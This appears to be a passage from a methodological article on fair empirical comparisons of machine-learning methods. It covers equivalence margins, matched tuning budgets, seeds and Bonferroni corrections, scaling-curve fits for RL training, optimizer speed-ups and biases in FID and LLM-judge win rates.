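Many of the rankings reported so far changed when researchers tuned the losing method, trained for longer or used a different scoring rule. A sound comparison rules out these factors as the cause of a difference. The researchers decide in advance how large a difference would matter, and they give both methods the same data, compute and tuning. They repeat the runs with new random seeds, account for the number of comparisons they make, and check the result at other model sizes and on other tasks.

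### The margin and the resources

Researchers who choose the margin after seeing the scores can call a 0.8-point lead an improvement or a tie, depending on which they hoped for. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*, suggest starting from questions such as which difference would change a decision. Drug testing has a fixed rule that a new version of a drug counts as equivalent if the 90% confidence interval for its ratio to the original lies between 0.80 and 1.25. For language models, the margin has to come from the decision at hand. A developer might require a 3-point gain to switch from DPO to PPO, which costs far more to run, but only 1 point to change a single line of the loss.

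Unequal data or compute can produce a gap that the method didn't cause. At super-resolution, a diffusion model easily beat a small GAN but lost to a GAN of its own size, and SFT caught up with GRPO once it had as many answers to learn from. Compute is hard to match because methods divide their work differently. In one training step, a GAN may update its discriminator several times, while a diffusion model makes many quick passes at different noise levels. When Kindji, Rojas-Barahona and colleagues compared generators of tabular data, such as customer records, in *Under the Hood of Tabular Data Generation Models* (2024), they adjusted the steps until each took roughly the same amount of computation.

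### An equal tuning budget

Suppose a researcher tries 50 random hyperparameter settings for a new method and 5 for an old one, then reports the best score of each. Suppose also that the two methods are identical, so every setting's score comes from the same normal distribution. If $F(v)$ is the probability that one setting scores at most $v$, then all $n$ settings score at most $v$ with probability $F(v)^n$. As *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* (2020) sets out, the expected best score is

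$$\mathbb E[\max(V_1,\dots,V_n)]=\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} v\,dF(v)^n.$$

For a normal distribution, this gives the following values, in standard deviations above the mean:

| Settings tried | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected best score | 0 | 0.56 | 1.16 | 1.54 | 2.25 | 2.51 |

Tuning alone gives the new method an expected lead of about 1.1 standard deviations. If the standard deviation between settings is 3 points, that is a lead of 3.3 points. The new method also wins about 91% of such comparisons, because the best of 55 equally promising settings has a 50 in 55 chance of being one of its 50. In the table, going from 50 settings to 100 raises the expected best score much less than going from 5 to 10, so unequal budgets distort the comparison most when one of them is small.

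A lead gained by trying more settings may remain on a fresh test set or with new seeds. It will disappear when the researcher retrains the model if the best setting won by luck, but it will remain if that setting is really better, even though this isn't evidence that the method is better. *A Boo(n) for Evaluating Architecture Performance* (2018) found that validation scores, which researchers use to choose a model, predicted test scores well when the differences came from hyperparameters. In that case, teams that train more models can expect better test scores, so results from different teams aren't directly comparable.

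Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, recommend reporting the expected best validation score for each number of settings, from one up to the total tried. They tested two classifiers that sort film reviews into five grades, with 50 random settings each. Logistic regression, a simple linear method, had the higher expected score with up to about 10 settings, and a convolutional network did with more. The final scores alone would have shown only the convolutional network ahead.

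Researchers can estimate the curve from the scores they have already collected, without extra training runs. If three settings scored 50, 60 and 70, the estimate for a budget of two is the average best score over all ways of drawing twice from these three with repeats allowed, which is 64.4. Drawing without repeats gives the unbiased estimate, 66.7. Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2021) compared three estimators in *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum* and found that the two biased ones led to the fewest wrong conclusions about which model was better, so a small bias can be worth accepting if it makes the estimate less variable.

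It isn't obvious what an equal budget means. Two methods can get the same number of settings or the same amount of computing time, and the choice can affect the result. Kindji and colleagues tested this on 16 data sets, using a classifier that tried to tell generated records from real ones. A score of 0.5 means that it could do no better than guess, and 1 means that it separated them perfectly. These are median scores, so lower is better:

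| Generator | Default settings | Extensive tuning | Limited tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| TVAE (variational autoencoder) | 0.98 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| CTGAN (GAN) | 0.99 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| TabDDPM (diffusion) | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.72 |
| TabSyn (diffusion) | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.81 |

For extensive tuning, Kindji and colleagues tried 300 settings for each split of the data, or 100 for TabSyn because it was slow. For limited tuning, they tried 50 settings for every generator, with at most 20 minutes each. The diffusion models did best after extensive tuning, but their advantage was no longer significant when all the models had the same limited budget. TabSyn fell behind because it first has to train an autoencoder, which had only 10 minutes. TabDDPM still had the best median, so the limited test doesn't show that the methods are equal.

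### Seeds and repeated comparisons

New seeds show how much of a gap could be luck. In Li's experiment with DPO and 19 variants, ORPO averaged 53.89% with a standard deviation of 0.60, and DPO averaged 49.76% with a standard deviation of 2.27. Each had five runs. The difference is 4.13 points, and its standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.60^2}{5}+\frac{2.27^2}{5}}\approx1.05.$$

Welch's method, which allows for unequal standard deviations, multiplies this by about 2.65 to get a 95% confidence interval of 1.3 to 6.9 points. If this were the only comparison, one would conclude that ORPO was better.

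But ORPO was the best of 19 variants. With 19 independent comparisons and no real differences, the chance of at least one false positive at the 5% level is $1-0.95^{19}$, or 62%. To guard against this, Li's Bonferroni correction raises the multiplier from 2.65 to about 5.95. The corrected interval runs from −2.1 to 10.4 points. The difference is not significant because the interval includes zero, but the interval also includes a gain of 10 points, far more than most developers would need to switch. These data don't show whether ORPO is slightly worse than DPO, equal to it or much better. The 4.13 points probably overstate its advantage, since the top score among many variants tends to be partly due to chance.

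According to Li's appendix, five seeds give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 1 point, or 0.8 standard deviations. That is much too optimistic, because an ordinary test needs about 26 runs per method for that chance, and nearly 50 with the correction. All these calculations assume that the five runs were independent, which the seed bug in Li's software puts in doubt.

### Showing that two methods are the same

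To show that two methods perform equally well, researchers can use an equivalence test, which reverses the usual burden of proof by assuming that the methods differ by at least the margin $\delta$. One test checks whether the new method could be worse by $\delta$ or more, and another checks whether it could be better by that much. If researchers can reject both possibilities at the 5% level, they count the methods as equivalent. Tomek and colleagues explain that this happens exactly when the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies between $-\delta$ and $\delta$.

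One of Li's variants uses a hinge loss, which stops pushing two answers apart once the gap between them is large enough. It averaged 49.87%, 0.11 points above DPO. The ordinary test gave a p-value of 0.94, which is not by itself strong evidence of a tie. The 90% interval for the difference runs from −2.7 to 2.9 points, so these runs support equivalence within 3 points but not within 2. For ORPO, the interval runs from 2.0 to 6.3, so calling it equivalent to DPO would require a margin of at least 6.3 points.

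A large, precise study can find a difference that is statistically significant but too small to matter. If the confidence interval for the new method's advantage ran from 0.2 to 0.6 points, and only differences of at least 1 point mattered, the new method would be better but the two would be equivalent for practical purposes.

Certifying equivalence takes many runs. If two methods are truly equal and their scores have standard deviation $s$, a normal approximation gives

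$$n\approx\frac{17\,s^2}{\delta^2}$$

runs per method for an 80% chance of passing the test. For DPO and the hinge variant, $s$ is about 2.35, so a margin of 2 points would take about 24 runs each and a margin of 1 point about 95.

*Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* (Knopov and Shvai, 2026) describes an earlier study by Knopov that had too few runs to reliably test whether two ways of training a classifier to recognize unfamiliar images were equivalent. The study measured AUROC, the probability that the classifier rates a random unfamiliar image as stranger than a random familiar one. The average AUROCs differed by less than 0.006, but an equivalence test with a margin of 0.01 failed. With only two runs per method, the test had about a 3% chance of passing. Even if the methods were exactly equal, an 80% chance would have required twelve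 runs each.

A larger test set can't replace these runs. Knopov and Shvai split the variance of a score into a part $\sigma^2$ from the seed and a part $v$ from the choice of test images. If every run has its own test images, the average of $n$ runs has variance $(\sigma^2+v)/n$. More test images reduce $v$ but not $\sigma^2$. In practice, all runs usually share one test set, and the result then applies to that set. Researchers need several benchmarks to find out whether it holds more widely, however many seeds they use.

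### A higher ceiling or faster progress

Two methods can differ after a fixed amount of training because one improves faster or because one can reach a higher final score. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, separated these effects for online reinforcement learning on math problems. They trained a model with 8 billion weights in many ways, using more than 400,000 GPU-hours in total, and regularly tested it on 1,000 problems held out from training. To each run they fitted the curve

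$$R_C=R_0+\frac{A-R_0}{1+(C_{\rm mid}/C)^B}.$$

Here $R_C$ is the share of answers that are correct after $C$ GPU-hours, $R_0$ is the share at the start, and $A$ is the ceiling the curve approaches. $C_{\rm mid}$ is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and $B$ sets how steeply the curve rises. A change that affects only $C_{\rm mid}$ or $B$ makes training more or less efficient without changing the final score.

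Two of their runs show why this matters. With a batch size of 768, they estimated $A=0.610$, $C_{\rm mid}=2{,}542$ and $B=1.92$. With a batch size of 2,048, the values were 0.645, 10,909 and 1.70. If both runs start with 30% correct answers (an assumed value), the curves give:

| GPU-hours | Batch size 768 | Batch size 2,048 |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 0.52 | 0.35 |
| 16,000 | 0.60 | 0.53 |
| 50,000 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
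| 100,000 | 0.61 | 0.64 |

A comparison that stopped at 16,000 GPU-hours would show the smaller batch ahead by 7 points, but one that continued to 100,000 GPU-hours would show the larger batch ahead.

Khatri and colleagues tested changes to a basic recipe that used the loss of DAPO, a variant of GRPO. Replacing that loss with either CISPO or GSPO raised the ceiling considerably. Computing the network's last layer with 32-bit numbers raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. This precision is a detail of the software and not part of the training method, yet changing it had a larger effect than many changes of loss in earlier comparisons. Researchers who compare methods using different software could therefore mistake a difference in precision for a difference in method. Longer answers and larger models also raised the ceiling.

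Other choices mainly changed efficiency, including how the loss averages over tokens and answers, how training rescales the advantages, how problems are selected by difficulty, and how long answers are penalized. Letting the model keep generating answers while its weights were being updated also saved a lot of time, because the processors were idle less. Khatri and colleagues say in one place that this last choice leaves the ceiling about the same, but in another that it is one of the few choices that shift it.

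They then combined the best choices into a recipe called ScaleRL and undid them one at a time, training each version for 16,000 GPU-hours. This time, every version's ceiling was within 0.02 of the others, the margin of error they had estimated from three repeated ScaleRL runs. Going back to the DAPO loss lowered $B$ from 2.01 to 1.77 but left the ceiling about the same, and so did removing the 32-bit calculation.

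The effect of a change can depend on the rest of the recipe. The 32-bit calculation corrects small mismatches between the software that generates the answers and the software that trains on them. The DAPO loss is sensitive to these mismatches, but a model trained with CISPO may have little need for the correction. The early tests were also much shorter, usually 3,500 to 4,000 GPU-hours, so their ceilings are less certain. Betker's thesis allows methods to differ in speed, so it has to be judged by the ceilings. The ScaleRL experiments fit the thesis and the early ones don't, but all the ceilings are extrapolations.

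The results for CISPO also help explain why it failed so badly in Li's study. Both CISPO and GRPO use the ratio of a token's current probability to its probability when the model wrote it. Li limited this ratio to between 0.8 and 1.2, and 73% to 85% of the ratios hit a limit. Khatri and colleagues set only an upper limit, and limits of 4, 5 and 8 worked about equally well. The failure therefore more likely came from Li's settings, or a difference in the software, than from the loss itself.

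### Claimed speed-ups

An optimizer's apparent gain in efficiency can shrink under a fair comparison. AdamW has long been the standard optimizer for training language models, and many papers claim that a new one is 1.4 to 2 times as fast. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, tested AdamW and ten other optimizers on models with 0.1 to 1.2 billion weights. They define the speed-up as the amount of text AdamW needs to reach a given loss, divided by the amount the other optimizer needs. If AdamW needs 28 billion tokens and the other optimizer needs 20 billion, the speed-up is 1.4.

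In one study, researchers tuned every optimizer separately for models of up to about half a billion weights, changing one hyperparameter at a time until no change lowered the loss further. No optimizer was then more than 1.4 times as fast as AdamW. Much of the advantage that earlier papers had claimed over AdamW came from tuning AdamW badly. Several of them had used the settings published for GPT-3, and changing only the learning rate made AdamW up to twice as fast.

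Giving every optimizer the same settings isn't fair either. Weight decay, which pulls the weights towards zero during training, worked best at about 0.1 for AdamW and about 0.6 for an optimizer called Lion. Any shared value would put at least one of them at a disadvantage.

The advantage also shrank as models grew. The fastest optimizers, including Muon and Soap, were about 1.3 to 1.4 times as fast as AdamW on the smallest models and only about 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion weights. At that size, the slightly lower loss no longer improved the average score on ten benchmarks, which was 67.15 for AdamW and 66.98 for Muon. Betker's thesis implies this pattern, though optimizers are only one part of a training method. With more text per weight, however, the speed-ups of Muon, Soap and a third optimizer, Kron, grew, and Soap overtook Muon.

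Wen and colleagues also warn against comparing models before training ends. Developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of a run, and the loss curves of two optimizers can cross several times as this happens. The ranking halfway through may therefore differ from the final one.

### Faults in the measures

All these precautions fail if the measure is biased towards one method. One of FID's several known biases is that even a perfect generator scores above zero, because researchers estimate the statistics from a limited number of images. With a single normally distributed feature of variance $\sigma^2$ and $N$ images in each set, the expected value is about $3\sigma^2/N$. Real FID uses 2,048 features, whose covariance matrix has about 2.1 million distinct entries to estimate, so the error is much larger. This helps explain why two sets of real CIFAR-10 images had an FID of about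 5.2. Scores based on 10,000 images therefore aren't comparable with scores based on 50,000. The bias also depends on how much a generator's images vary, so it doesn't cancel out when researchers compare two models.

FID also uses only the mean and covariance of image features. A feature that is always −1 or 1, with equal probability, has the same mean and variance as one that follows a standard bell curve, so FID doesn't measure the difference between them. As with the GANs, FID can be misleadingly low if a generator copies its training images or learns from ImageNet labels.

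Reporting a second measure can reveal some of these problems. In *Evaluating Generative Adversarial Networks on Explicitly Parameterized Distributions*, O'Brien, Groh and Dubey (2018) trained 16 kinds of GAN on artificial data from known distributions, which let them measure the error directly in three standard ways. The ranking depended on the measure, and no GAN was best on all three for any of the data sets. But the measures treated each dimension separately, so a generator could match the data on every dimension and still get the relationships between dimensions wrong.

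Language-model judges are biased towards long answers, which matters especially in preference training because losses such as R-DPO and SimPO directly affect length. Suppose a judge picks the first of two answers with probability $\sigma(q+c)$, where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid, $q$ is the answer's lead in quality and $c$ is a bonus for being longer. If two methods produce equally good answers but one produces longer ones, with $c = 0.5$, that method wins 62% of the time.

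To compute a length-controlled win rate, researchers estimate $c$ from many comparisons and then set it to zero, which would bring the 62% back to 50%. This works if the judge is biased toward longer answers. But if the longer answers are better because they include useful content, the correction removes part of a real advantage. Researchers can check for this by reporting average lengths and asking people to compare answers of similar length. Where possible, they can also add tasks with known correct answers, such as math problems, so that the score doesn't depend on a judge's preferences.

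### The cost of doing it properly

The usual objection is that no one has enough compute to run such a comparison at the largest scale. The longest run by Khatri and colleagues took 100,000 GPU-hours. Trying 50 settings for each of two methods at that length would take 10 million GPU-hours, 25 times as much as their whole study, without repeating any run with a new seed. Small models need much less compute, but the gap between methods can change with model size. As models got larger, the gap between optimizers shrank, while the gap between pairwise and pointwise preference losses grew.

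Researchers can, however, tune small models at several sizes and predict good settings for a larger one. Wen and colleagues tuned each optimizer on 12 combinations of model size and amount of data. For each important hyperparameter $h$, they then fitted

$$h(N,D)=\alpha N^{-a}D^{-b}+\beta,$$

where $N$ is the number of weights, $D$ is the amount of training data, and the other letters are constants to estimate. They tested the prediction with a full search for AdamW at 1.2 billion weights. The predicted settings gave a loss within 0.003 of the best one found. This is encouraging, but it was one test of one optimizer, at little more than twice the size of the largest model used to fit the formula.

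Researchers can also stop runs early and extrapolate. Khatri and colleagues fitted their curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of the longest run, and it closely predicted the next 50,000. The result depends on choosing the right curve. A power law, which researchers normally use for pretraining, predicted from the same data that the model would eventually solve every problem, but the model levelled off at about 65%. Extrapolation also can't predict a breakdown. The basic recipe became unstable after about 3,500 GPU-hours, which a curve fitted to its earlier progress would have missed.

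Searching a smaller range of settings can also shorten tuning. After their extensive tuning, Kindji and colleagues kept only the ranges that had often contained the best settings, and searched these in the limited test. TVAE and CTGAN did about as well as before, after minutes of tuning instead of hours, but TabDDPM lost some quality. Finding the smaller ranges also required the extensive search first.

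A comparison with limited tuning may be more relevant to a developer with a small budget, because a method that wins only after 300 trials is of little use to someone who can run only 10. Such a comparison is sound as long as researchers state the budget and don't claim that the ranking would hold with more tuning. For larger budgets and models, they can make a forecast that others can check. Wen and colleagues did this for Muon, predicting from 16 smaller runs that it would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion weights, at least with a modest amount of training text.
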